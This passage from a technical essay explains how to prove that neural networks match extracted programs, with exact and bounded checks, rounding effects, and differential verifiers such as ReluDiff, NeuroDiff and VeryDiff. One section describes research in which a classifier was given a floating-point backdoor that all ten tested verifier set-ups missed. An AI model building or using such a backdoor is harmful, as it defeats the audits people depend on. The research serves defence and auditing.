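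If the matrices contained exact zeros and ones, and the arithmetic preserved them, there would be no leakage and the assumption would hold. The sharpened networks' matrices are extremely close to this, but not exact. One could round them, but the result would be the extracted machine written as matrices.

### Steps that read only a bounded view

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) removes the hidden state that could drift. The network is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that processes text and images, with an added set of trained weights. It does arithmetic on a sheet of square cells, much as children learn to. At each step it receives the name of an operation and a picture of three cells, and it outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary code, called the runtime, writes these on the sheet and selects the next three cells, and nothing else passes from one step to the next.

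This keeps the number of possible views small. In column addition, the three cells hold a carry (blank or 1) and two digits (each blank or 0 to 9), so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views. Multiplication has 1,553 views, and subtraction and division add another 651, for a total of 2,446. Adding two thousand-digit numbers takes about a thousand steps, but the network's input at each step is one of the same 242 views.

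Let f(v) be the network's output on view v and T(v) the correct output from a table. In the reference run, the runtime uses T in place of the network. Mohsenvand's main theorem is that the network's run matches the reference run at every step of every problem in a given set if and only if f(v) = T(v) for every view v that comes up in those reference runs.

The "if" part follows by induction. Both runs start with the same sheet. As long as the sheets are the same, the runtime selects the same view, the network's output equals the table's, and the sheets are still the same after the next step. The simulation relation is equality, because the sheet holds everything that one step passes to the next. For the "only if" part, suppose that f and T differ on some view that comes up. The runtime then writes different things on the two sheets, so the runs diverge at that step.

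The theorem has three premises.

- The network's output depends on the view alone. The same view must always give the same output, whatever came before it.
- The reference runs present only views from the table. For division and square roots, this takes some care in how the runtime scales the numbers beforehand.
- Different outputs lead to different sheets. Only the "only if" part needs this. If the runtime ignored the carry in some column, the network could get that carry wrong and the run would still match.

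Running parity fits this pattern. The runtime stores the parity so far as a written 0 or 1, passes it to N′ with the next bit, and writes down the rounded result. There are only four possible views, and N′ is right on all of them after rounding, so the system is correct on strings of every length, including length 398, where the recurrent version fails.

Mohsenvand ran all 2,446 views on the laptop that would run the model. Every view passed, and the run took three and a half minutes. The smallest margin was 3.02, for 5 + 6 without a carry, so by the margin lemma, a disturbance that changes each score by less than 1.51 cannot change which score is highest. Processing several views together changes the scores, by up to 1.09 in a test with randomly composed batches.

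Mohsenvand also proved the theorem in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically. The Lean proof covers the link between views and runs. It assumes that the runtime presents only views from the table and that the schoolbook procedures compute the right function. The first assumption has support outside Lean, since the runtime checks each view as it runs and a reference implementation found no exception in 1,000 random problems per procedure. The procedures are standard, and the runtime that implements them is a few hundred lines of conventional code.

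The table isn't an extracted program in the usual sense, because it existed before the network was trained on it. (Without the added weights, the model passed 12 of the 2,446 views.) The proof would be the same for an extracted table. Mohsenvand traces the idea behind the proof to Edward Moore's 1956 work on finite machines and to a 2017 paper by Cai, Shin and Song, who verified networks that had learned recursive programs.

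### When steps can read earlier steps

Language models usually violate the first premise, because a model that writes out its reasoning can read all the earlier steps at each new one. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is enough in this case, by constructing, for any given set, a model that passes it and fails later.

The task could hardly be simpler. There are two states, u and v, and one input symbol, a, which leaves the state as it is. Starting from u, the right answer is always u. The model has two parts. One looks up the current state and gives it a score of 1. The other is an attention head that adds

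4k / (C + n)

to the score of v, where n is the number of tokens in the context after the first one, k is the number of these that are a, and C is a constant. The constant depends on the longest test. If that has 100 tokens, C is 305.

In a short context the head contributes almost nothing. With eight tokens, three of them a, it adds 12/313, or about 0.04. But each step adds an input symbol and a state to the context, so about half of its tokens are a, and the contribution slowly rises towards 2. At step 151 it is 0.998 and the model still outputs u. At step 152 it is 1.002, and the model switches to v and stays there. The model still passes every test of up to 100 tokens. If each step had access only to the current state and symbol, the same model would be correct for inputs of every length.

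The theorem concerns tests of the model's outputs. Anyone who reads this model's weights can work out that it fails at step 152, so the theorem doesn't rule out a proof for a model that reads its own earlier steps. Mohsenvand gives a sufficient condition for such a model to be right at every length, which is that the earlier steps never change any score by more than τ and every margin is above 2τ. Like bounded leakage, this condition covers infinitely many contexts, and someone would have to prove it from the weights.

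### A finite table inside a looped network

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, proves a result for inputs of every length about networks that keep a state. The proof works because the state consists of bits. The task is to read sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and answer whether one person is an ancestor of another. A frozen language model reads the individual sentences, and a small trained network, the block, combines the facts. The block runs in a loop and keeps three bits for every pair of mentions. In each pass, it can use stored facts about mentions a and k, and about k and b, to add a fact about a and b, but it can never remove a fact.

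The block was trained on texts of 1 to 16 statements. Combined with a language model of 7 billion parameters, it answered every test question correctly in texts of up to 1,000 statements. Because its rules for updating bits form a finite table, two finite checks on the trained weights can determine whether the block ever answers yes when the correct answer is no, and whether it finds every chain of ancestors within its available passes.

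Of 28 training runs, 23 learned the task, and the checks prove all 23 resulting blocks correct for texts of every length. Lean has also checked the proofs for nine of them. Mohsenvand widened the argument three times after seeing which blocks it had missed. The proofs are still valid, but 23 out of 23 isn't the success rate of a method fixed in advance.

The checks also rejected the five runs that had failed to learn. A test with no limit on passes would have missed one of these failures, because without a limit the block was right on all 3,000 random texts. It needed two passes for every statement in a chain, and with the permitted number of passes it went wrong on chains of four or more statements.

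The proofs cover texts in which nobody is their own ancestor and questions about two different people. They show that the block's answer is right if it receives the right facts about which mentions refer to the same person and which of two people is the parent. The language model's accuracy in supplying these facts was measured rather than proved. The large model read 24,190 of 24,192 test sentences correctly, and a majority vote over sentences with the same wording corrected the other two. Without the vote, accuracy on texts of 1,000 statements was 98.96%, because a chain that runs through a misread sentence gives the wrong answer. A smaller model read one of the wordings correctly only 57% of the time.

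The proofs don't apply to the human-written stories from the CLUTRR benchmark. On these stories, the block weighs uncertain readings against each other and picks the most probable derivation, so its answer is no longer one of the bits that the checks cover. Both of Mohsenvand's papers are unreviewed preprints, but anyone can rerun the published Lean proofs for the arithmetic system.

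## Continuous inputs: why exact agreement usually fails

The proofs for finite domains and for inputs of every length dealt with bits, digits and tokens, which are discrete. But many networks read measurements, which can take any value in a range. Exact agreement with an extracted program is then rare, for three reasons: the program's output may jump where the network's can't, an exact program may be too long to be useful, and the network that runs on the computer differs slightly from the one in the proof.

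### Jumps

Suppose the exclusive-or network N accepts any two numbers between 0 and 1, so that the domain is the unit square. The extracted program now needs a rule for inputs like 0.3, and the obvious one is a threshold:

```python
def P(x1, x2):
    return int((x1 > 0.5) != (x2 > 0.5))
```

N and P agree at all four corners. Elsewhere, N depends only on s = x₁ + x₂. If s is at most 1, only the first ReLU contributes, so N = s. If s is above 1, N = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. As s goes from 0 to 2, N therefore rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and its rounded output is 1 on the diagonal band where s lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

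| Part of the square | P | N after rounding | Area where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both inputs at most 0.5 | 0 | 1 if s > 0.5 | 1/8 |
| both inputs above 0.5 | 0 | 1 if s < 1.5 | 1/8 |
| one input above 0.5 | 1 | 1, except at two points | 0 |

The decisions therefore differ on a quarter of the square. At (0.3, 0.3), for instance, N returns 0.6, which rounds to 1, while P returns 0. The raw error is largest at (0.5, 0.5), where N returns 1 and P returns 0.

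More training could shrink the region of disagreement, but no ReLU network can match P closely everywhere. The argument has two premises.

1. The network is continuous, so its output changes as little as one likes if the input changes little enough. Linear maps and ReLUs are both continuous, and so is any chain of them.
2. The program jumps by J somewhere in the domain. This means that there are inputs u and v in the domain, as close together as one likes, with |P(u) − P(v)| ≥ J.

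Now take any small number η and choose u and v so close together that N changes by at most η between them. Then

J ≤ |P(u) − P(v)| ≤ |P(u) − N(u)| + |N(u) − N(v)| + |N(v) − P(v)|.

The middle term is at most η, so the errors at u and v add up to at least J − η, and one of them is at least (J − η)/2. Since η can be arbitrarily small, ε-equivalence is false for every ε below J/2. P jumps by 1, so no ReLU network can stay within 0.49 of it on the whole square.

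A steeper network shows what training can and can't achieve. Pass each input through the ramp

r(x) = ReLU(k(x − ½) + ½) − ReLU(k(x − ½) − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 1/k around ½, and feed the results into N. For k = 1 the ramp changes nothing, and the decisions differ from P's on a quarter of the square. In general they differ on 1/(4k²) of it, which is one part in 40,000 for k = 100. But the output at (0.5, 0.5) is still 1, so the largest error is still 1. Meanwhile, a network that returns 0.5 for every input has a largest error of 0.5, the smallest possible, and is useless. For a program that jumps, the disagreement rate is a much better measure of quality than the largest error.

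The second premise holds for many extracted programs. A continuous function on a connected domain, such as a square, can't change from one whole number to another without taking the values in between. A program that returns only whole numbers must therefore jump by at least 1 somewhere, unless it is constant. This covers programs that return labels, bits or table entries.

**Programs without jumps.** An if-statement doesn't always cause a jump, however. The program `return a if a > b else b` computes the maximum of two numbers, and its two branches meet where a = b. A ReLU network can match it exactly on all real inputs, because

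max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

If b is larger, the ReLU adds the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. Bollig's maximum network works this way, but it needs two more ReLUs to carry one of the inputs through the hidden layer. N also has an exact program on the unit square, `return 1 - abs(x1 + x2 - 1)`. I think this objection is right, and it limits the argument to programs that jump. It also suggests that some programs jump only because someone wrote a rule for the corners and guessed at the rest.

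Two other changes to the claim avoid the argument. One is to leave gaps in the domain by requiring each input to be within d of 0 or 1. Then s is within 2d of its value at the nearest corner, so N differs from P by at most 2d, and the decisions agree whenever d is below 0.25. The domain is then four separate squares, and P's jumps fall in the gaps between them.

The other is to compare decisions, which can jump even when the network is continuous. The program `return int(0.5 < x1 + x2 < 1.5)` makes the same decision as N on every pair of real numbers, although its raw output is off by 0.5 at the edges of the band. But decisions agree everywhere only if the program's boundaries are exactly the network's. The untidy network N′ switches where 1.02x₁ + 0.99x₂ is 0.5 or 1.5. These boundaries are slightly tilted, so N′ and the program disagree on thin slivers that make up about 0.6% of the square.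 The untidy weights had no effect on decisions on {0, 1}², but on a continuous domain almost any error in the weights moves the boundary and leaves some inputs on the wrong side.

### Programs that list every piece

Every ReLU network has some program that matches it exactly, because one can write out the network's own arithmetic as code, though this explains nothing. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes a more informative conversion, which turns the network into nested if-statements.

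The input to each ReLU in the first layer is a linear function of x, so whether the unit is on is a simple test on x. Once all these tests have been answered, every ReLU in the layer either passes its input through or returns 0. The layer has become linear, and one can multiply its weights into those of the next layer. The next layer's tests then also become linear tests on x. After the last layer, a single linear formula remains for each combination of answers. For N, the result is

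```python
s = x1 + x2
if s <= 0: return 0
if s <= 1: return s
return 2 - s
```

The program has three cases because the fourth on/off combination is impossible.

Aytekin also converted a trained network with one input that approximates x². It has four hidden units, so the tree starts with 2⁴ = 16 cases. Many of them are impossible, since an input below −1.16 can't also be above 0.32. Five remain:

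```python
if x < -1.16: return -3.67*x - 3.22
if x < 0.11:  return -1.00*x - 0.12
if x < 0.32:  return  2.37*x - 0.50
if x <= 1:    return  0.55*x + 0.09
return 3.47*x - 2.83
```

A reader can see from this program that the network didn't learn that x² is symmetric. Above x = 1, the network's output follows a straight line, so it returns about 32 for x = 10 instead of 100.

The listing isn't quite exact because its coefficients have only two decimals. At x = 0.11, the second line gives −0.23 and the third gives −0.2393. The network is continuous, so by the jump argument the listing must be wrong by at least 0.0046 near that point. Full-length coefficients would make the listing exact but harder to read.

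An exact program that works by cases needs one case for every linear piece of the network, and the number of pieces can be enormous. A list that long explains no more than the weights do, so a readable program usually can't be exact.

For one hidden layer, there is a simple formula for the number of pieces. Each ReLU switches along a line, plane or hyperplane, which cuts the input space in two. If m of these cuts are in general position (no two parallel, no three lines through one point, and so on), they divide a space with n inputs into

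C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For m = n = 2 this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. N has only three because its two lines are parallel. With 64 units, the number depends enormously on the number of inputs.

| Inputs | Regions for 64 hidden units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 5 | 8.3 million |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 64 or more | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

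With few inputs, the conversion can therefore be practical. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert networks that choose among a few actions into decision trees. They track which inputs can reach each branch and split on a ReLU only if it is on for some of those inputs and off for others. They state that the tree's size grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. The tree always picks the same action as the network, so one can verify the tree, which doesn't need to be readable for this purpose, and still run the network. This made verification up to 21 times faster for a simulated car that has to climb a hill and twice as fast for a pole balanced on a cart.

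*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, the maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with a network's depth but only polynomially with its width. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that even a single layer can have exponentially many pieces if it has enough inputs. *Locally Constant Networks* shows similar growth for decision trees, since a network with M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves.

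The exclusive-or network is enough to see why depth matters. If both inputs are the same number x between 0 and 1, N returns 1 − |2x − 1|, which goes up to 1 and back down. Feeding that output into both inputs of a second copy of N gives two such peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. Twenty copies use 40 ReLUs and have 1,048,576 linear pieces. But a very short program does the same:

```python
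for _ in range(20):
    x = 1 - abs(2*x - 1)
```

So a function with many linear pieces can still have a short exact program. It can't be written as a short list of cases, but a one-line loop can produce a million pieces. Sorting is a more natural example, since `sorted(x)` for 20 numbers has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ linear pieces, one for each order the numbers can come in. But the short program is exact only if the network's weights follow the pattern exactly, which training seldom achieves. With weights like those of N′, an exact loop would have to contain 1.02 and 0.99, and it would need different numbers for each copy if the copies were trained separately.

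Trained networks may have far fewer linear pieces than the maximum. The best evidence is *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019). Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of various shapes on handwritten digits and counted regions, meaning sets of inputs with the same on/off pattern. There are at least as many regions as linear pieces. They counted on flat two-dimensional slices of the input space, each through the origin and two training images. The count started near half the square of the number of units, which for 60 units is about 1,800 regions, compared with 2⁶⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸ conceivable patterns. During training it fell slightly and recovered, but it never grew exponentially. Training on random labels, which should reward complexity, didn't change the results much.

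For networks with a single input, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) similarly argues that each unit adds a constant number of pieces on average. Exponential growth, as in the twenty copies of N, requires very special weights.

These results support exact conversion for networks with one or two inputs and perhaps a few more. They don't help much with images, because a slice has two dimensions and the digit images have 784 pixels. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem bounds the average density of regions by roughly the number of units raised to the number of inputs, divided by a factorial. If there are fewer units than inputs, their bound is 2 raised to the number of units, which is no better than counting every pattern. For larger networks, Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, call enumerating the pieces prohibitive and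 estimate their number by sampling patterns instead. All these measurements are from small networks and are several years old.

The conversion also requires piecewise linear activation functions. A smooth function such as tanh has infinitely many slopes, and Aytekin notes that even one such unit makes the tree infinite. The softmax in a transformer's attention heads is also smooth, so an ordinary transformer can't be written as a finite list of linear pieces, and an exact program for it must contain the same exponentials.

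### Real numbers and rounded numbers

When a network exactly equals a program, the equality usually holds for an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds, and the difference can be large. Single-precision numbers have 24 significant bits, so the next one after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right in single precision, the result is 0, because the first addition rounds away the 1. The result is 1 in double precision, and also in single precision if the subtraction is done before adding the 1.

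Rounding can break the exact match between a network that computes the maximum as a + ReLU(b − a) and the program `max(a, b)`. If a = −16,777,216 and b = 1, then b − a rounds to 16,777,216 in single precision, so the network returns 0. The program only compares its inputs and correctly returns 1.

It can also break exclusive-or on the four inputs where everything has worked so far. Replace the 1 in N with a sum:

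M(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − d), where d = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

In real arithmetic, d is 1 and M equals N, so a solver would correctly prove that M computes exclusive-or on {0, 1}². In single precision, evaluating d from left to right gives 0, so M returns −(x₁ + x₂) and its rounded answer is never 1.

Researchers have produced failures like this in real tools that verify a network's robustness to small changes in an image. An equivalence proof in real arithmetic has the same weakness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, started with ordinary networks trained on digits and small colour photographs. They darkened each picture until the verifier MIPVerify only just certified the network as robust on it. Then they took the altered picture on which the verifier found the network least confident, and randomly changed its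 pixels by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ until the network's answer flipped.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 pictures with five implementations of the same network and contradicted the verifier in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation that used Winograd, the fastest convolution method, failed on 32 of the 64 pictures. MIPVerify's solver also uses floating point, so some of the contradictions may come from errors in the verifier. Jia and Rinard looked for pictures at the very edge of robustness, so 82 out of 320 isn't a failure rate for ordinary pictures.

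Szász and colleagues went further by building the networks themselves. They gave a digit classifier a unit that computes a sum like d and connected the unit to a backdoor that changes the classifier's answers. In one version, the network was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed a backdoor of this kind. In other versions, the backdoor depended on the order of addition. On one graphics card, accuracy was 0.11% when the network processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. The verifiers caught that backdoor, but they all missed a harder one, which none of the eight test environments happened to trigger.

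Ordinary training wouldn't produce such a unit. The experiments matter for auditors who check a network from someone they don't trust. A verifier that used exact arithmetic wouldn't help them, because it would correctly report that the real-valued network is harmless.

A proof should at least make clear which function it is about, including the arithmetic that function uses. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework of the same name that does this in the proof assistant Lean. The framework represents a network as a graph of operations and lets the user choose what kind of number those operations use.

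| Arithmetic | What a theorem covers |
|---|---|
| real numbers | the idealised network |
| intervals | ranges that contain the output for a whole region of inputs |
| rounded real numbers | a network that rounds after each operation, with lemmas that add up the errors |
| bit-level single precision | Lean's own model of the single-precision standard, including infinities and signed zeros |
| graphics-card code | nothing by itself; its agreement with the model is a stated assumption |

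When M is the graph, the statement "M equals exclusive-or on {0, 1}²" is provable over the real numbers but false in bit-level single precision. George and colleagues also prove that the two rounding models agree for basic arithmetic, as long as no value overflows or becomes undefined.

The last row of the table is the weak point, because TorchLean can record and test the assumption that a graphics card matches the model but doesn't prove that assumption. The bit-level model is also far too slow for everyday use. One stage of refining a controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in bit-level single precision, roughly 80,000 times as long.

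Bounding the difference between the network and the program may be a better goal than proving them exactly equal. If the real-valued network is within ε of the program, and rounding moves the network's output by at most ρ, then the deployed network is within ε + ρ of the program. On the unit square, the sum x₁ + x₂ in N is at most 2, so single precision rounds it by at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The remaining steps are exact here, and N's output changes by no more than the sum does, so the deployed N stays within 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the formula 1 − |x₁ + x₂ − 1|.

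The bound has to hold for the order of operations that the computer uses. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives valid bounds if it follows the same order and precision as the deployed network, and that it can miss possible outputs if the order varies. One can also bound all orders at once, at the price of a looser result. Each addition in single precision rounds by at most about 2⁻²⁴ times the size of the running total, and the total can't be much larger than the sum of the terms' absolute values. For n terms, the error is therefore at most about

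(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|).

For d this gives about 4, which is far too large to prove anything about M. The attempted proof fails, as it should, because the network doesn't work. In a deep network, later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones, so the bound may become too loose to be useful even if the network is harmless. Jia and Rinard also warn that a faster convolution method or a shorter number format can invalidate a bound derived for another implementation. Winograd convolution, one such faster method, does more than reorder the additions.

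If all activations are multiples of one step size and all weights are multiples of another, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. When the rounding error is less than half that product, moving the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. With whole-number weights and activations, for example, rounding to the nearest whole number removes any error below 0.5.

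I find the objection convincing for bounded error, but less so for decisions on a continuous domain. Where a continuous network switches from one answer to another, its two highest scores are equal, so the margin is zero and rounding can change the answer. For example, the program `return int(0.5 < x1 + x2 < 1.5)` makes the same decisions as N in real arithmetic. On the input (0.5, 2⁻²⁶), the exact sum is slightly above 0.5, and Python, which uses double precision, returns 1. A single-precision network rounds the sum to 0.5 and picks 0. A proof that the program and the deployed network make the same decisions must therefore exclude a thin band of inputs around each boundary. For N, excluding sums within 10⁻⁷ of 0.5 or 1.5 is enough.

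## Differential verification: bounding the difference directly

For a network with continuous inputs, a bound on the error is often the strongest claim one can prove. Even a small region contains infinitely many inputs, so the proof has to cover them all at once, usually by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers.

### What goes wrong with separate ranges

In interval arithmetic, if a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 3 and 5, then a + b lies between 4 and 7. ReLU turns the range [−1, 1] into [0, 1]. Applying such rules layer by layer gives a range that contains every output the network can produce on the region, though it may be much wider than the actual range of outputs.

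Subtraction makes it wider still. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) has the range [0, 1] and ReLU(1.01x) has the range [0, 1.01], so the calculated difference can be as large as 1.01. Subtracting the ranges allows the first function to return 0 while the second returns 1.01, which is impossible because both receive the same x.

Tracking the difference itself works better. Before the ReLU, the difference is 0.01x, which is at most 0.01 in absolute value. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the difference afterwards is also at most 0.01.

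Calculating with formulas solves part of the problem, since 1.01x − x simplifies to 0.01x. But no linear formula describes a ReLU that is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Tools that analyse one network at a time have to approximate such a ReLU separately in each network, which loses most of the cancellation.

In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) compared a network with an exact copy of itself. The verifier ReluVal ran for several hours without proving that the difference between the two outputs was small, and DeepPoly can't prove it however long it runs. The paper's own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

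### Pairing the neurons

ReluDiff works on two networks with the same architecture, such as a network and a version with rounded weights. It pairs each neuron with the neuron in the same position in the other network. For each pair, it stores bounds on the value a in one network, the value b in the other, and the difference Δ = a − b. Both networks receive the same input, so Δ is 0 at the input layer.

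Suppose that a linear layer multiplies b by w and a by w′. Then

w′a − wb = w′Δ + (w′ − w)b.

The new difference is the old difference scaled by a weight, plus the change in the weight times the neuron's value. For two identical networks, both terms are 0 in every layer, so ReluDiff easily passes the test with the copy.

A ReLU is harder to handle because, within a given region, it can be on for every input, off for every input, or unstable, meaning on for some inputs and off for others. A pair of ReLUs therefore has nine cases.

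| ReLU of a | ReLU of b | ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | on | Δ |
| on | off | a |
| off | on | −b |
| unstable | off | ReLU(a) |
| off | unstable | −ReLU(b) |
| unstable | on | Δ + ReLU(−a) |
| on | unstable | Δ − ReLU(−b) |
| unstable | unstable | somewhere between 0 and Δ |

In the last case, ReluDiff uses constants. If Δ lies between −0.01 and 0.02 before the ReLU, the difference lies between −0.01 and 0.02 after it. This is correct, but it discards the formula that relates Δ to the inputs. Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, keep the formula by using sloped bounds. If Δ ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

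−l(Δ − u)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) ≤ u(Δ − l)/(u − l).

Both bounds are linear in Δ, so later layers can still cancel terms against it.

The exclusive-or networks N and N′ have matching layers, so one can do the calculation by hand for the whole unit square. Before each ReLU, the difference between N′ and N is Δ = 0.02x₁ − 0.01x₂, which lies between −0.01 and 0.02. The ReLU for the sum is on everywhere, so it passes Δ through unchanged. The other ReLU is unstable in both networks, and the output subtracts twice its value.

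| Method | Bounds on N′ − N over the unit square |
|---|---|
| separate ranges | −4.02 to 4.01 |
| difference with constant bounds, as in ReluDiff | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| difference with sloped bounds, as in NeuroDiff | −0.02 to 0.02 |

With sloped bounds, the error is at most (Δ + 0.04)/3, which is 0.02 when Δ is largest. No method could prove a smaller bound, because the actual error at (1, 0) is 0.02. On this square, N equals `1 - abs(x1 + x2 - 1)`, so N′ is 0.02-equivalent to that one-line program on the whole square, not just at the corners.

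NeuroDiff also gives some unstable neurons a variable of their own. Suppose an unstable pair has a difference between −0.2 and 0.2, and a later layer adds it in one place and subtracts it in another. Tracking only ranges bounds the result between −0.4 and 0.4, while using a variable d for the difference gives d − d = 0. Each variable makes the matrices larger, and introducing one in a later layer removes the earlier ones from that neuron's formula. NeuroDiff therefore limits the number of variables and introduces them mainly in the first layers, where errors can grow through the most layers.

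Paulsen, Wang and colleagues show the combined effect on a small network with two hidden layers and a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Bounding each network separately puts the difference between −21.83 and 21.12, while ReluDiff puts it between −3.11 and 2.56. Sloped bounds narrow the range to between −1.97 and 1.42, and adding one extra variable narrows it to between −1.65 and 1.18.

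### Splitting the region

If the bounds are still too wide, the tools divide the region and try again on each part. For ReLU(x) and ReLU(1.01x), splitting [−1, 1] at 0 removes all approximation. Both ReLUs output 0 when x ≤ 0, so their difference is 0, and both pass their inputs through unchanged when x ≥ 0, so the difference is 0.01x.

ReluDiff chooses which input to split by comparing the gradients of the two networks, which measure how fast their outputs change with each input. Before splitting, it runs both networks on a few sample points to look for a counterexample. The search ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

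Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 problems with networks for ACAS Xu, handwritten digit recognition and human activity recognition from phone sensors. It proved 745 of them, while none of the other tools proved more than 413. NeuroDiff did better than ReluDiff on the same networks, comparing each with a copy that used 16-bit instead of 32-bit weights. For one ACAS Xu input region and ε = 0.01, it proved the bound for 41 of 45 networks, while an improved version of ReluDiff proved it for 15.

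The largest digit network had four hidden layers of 1,024 units. When 21 pixels of an image could take any value and the rest stayed fixed, NeuroDiff proved ε = 1 for all 100 test images in 17 minutes total. The improved ReluDiff proved it for 30 images in 40 hours. On this network, sloped bounds and extra variables each lowered the average bound more when combined with the other. With changes of up to 8 grey levels to every pixel, extra variables alone lowered it from 3.80 to 3.77, sloped bounds alone lowered it to 2.39, and using both lowered it to 1.30.

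Shortening the weights from 32 to 16 bits is about the easiest change to verify, since the two networks are almost identical, but it raises the problem of rounding. Teuber and colleagues left these networks out of their later comparison because no available equivalence tool, including their own, comes with a principled argument that its bounds hold in floating-point arithmetic.

### VeryDiff and zonotopes

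VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues presented in 2024, replaces ranges with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared variables, each of which lies between −1 and 1. For the unit square, one writes

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂.

The second ReLU of N then has the input x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂. Adding up the sizes of the coefficients shows that this lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU is unstable. VeryDiff approximates its output by a sloped band, which it expresses with a new variable:

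0.25 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃.

Here e₃ stands for the unknown error of the approximation. Every unstable neuron gets such a variable, which later layers can cancel, whereas NeuroDiff has to limit how many extra variables it adds. Linear layers add no approximation error, and the calculation is fast because a whole layer is represented as a matrix.

VeryDiff carries one zonotope for each network and another for the difference. The difference starts at zero, and the tool updates it at each ReLU using the nine cases. It adds a new error variable to the difference in three of them, when one ReLU is unstable and the other is on, or when both are unstable. For N and N′, these rules bound the difference between −0.02 and 0.03. This is slightly looser than the bound from NeuroDiff's rules, because a zonotope's upper and lower bounds at a ReLU must be parallel, while NeuroDiff can choose their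 slopes separately.

If the bound exceeds ε, VeryDiff cuts the region in half along the input dimension with the largest estimated influence on the output, including the influence it has by making ReLUs unstable. This procedure is not guaranteed to prove every true claim.

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on 306 ACAS Xu problems with ε = 0.05 and 701 digit problems with ε = 1. The second network in each pair was a pruned version of the first. The input regions in the digit problems were small neighbourhoods of given images. Each tool had two minutes per problem.

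| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv (path enumeration) | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv (mixed-integer) | 16 | 3 | not fully run | not fully run |

On the ACAS Xu problems that VeryDiff and the tool it was compared with both solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, 141 times as fast as Marabou and over 7,000 times as fast as MILPEquiv. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than VeryDiff on the digit problems, probably because it starts with a dedicated search for them. In a separate comparison on a slightly different property, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu problems and 457 digit problems, while NeuroDiff proved 121 and 410.

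These figures compare whole tools, which differ in many ways. To isolate the effect of tracking the difference, Teuber and colleagues turned off this tracking in VeryDiff and subtracted the two networks' zonotopes instead. The number of proofs fell from 352 to 23 on the digit problems, but only from 150 to 149 on ACAS Xu. Splitting the input region can make up for poor bounds on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but not on the digit networks, which have 784 inputs and therefore too many directions to split.

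### Which relations gain

Tracking the difference helps with ε-equivalence but not with plain decision equivalence. On a larger set of problems with the same pruned digit networks, VeryDiff proved equal decisions in 885 cases with difference tracking and 895 without. The extra calculation slowed VeryDiff down without helping it prove equivalence.

The margin lemma explains why. Suppose the tool has proved that every score differs by at most 0.01. If we know only that the first network picks answer k, then k may be tied with another answer and could trail it by 0.02 in the second network, so the bound doesn't prove that the second network also picks k. If the first network has a confidence of at least 0.9, its answer leads by at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and therefore still leads by at least about 2.18 in the second network.

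Teuber and colleagues tested whether pairs of small networks make the same decisions above a confidence threshold. The networks classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, and they had pruned and retrained one network in each pair. Of 1,600 problems, 1,427 had counterexamples. VeryDiff proved 77 of the remaining 173, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the problems that both solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of about 324.

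Without difference tracking, VeryDiff still proved 73, so tracking mainly made it faster. In one case, with a threshold of 0.9, VeryDiff finished in 300 seconds with tracking. Without it, VeryDiff made four times as many splits in ten minutes and covered only 19% of the region. The advantage shrinks as the threshold approaches 1, because the claim then covers few inputs and is easy to prove even without tracking. It should also vanish near ½, where the claim becomes decision equivalence.

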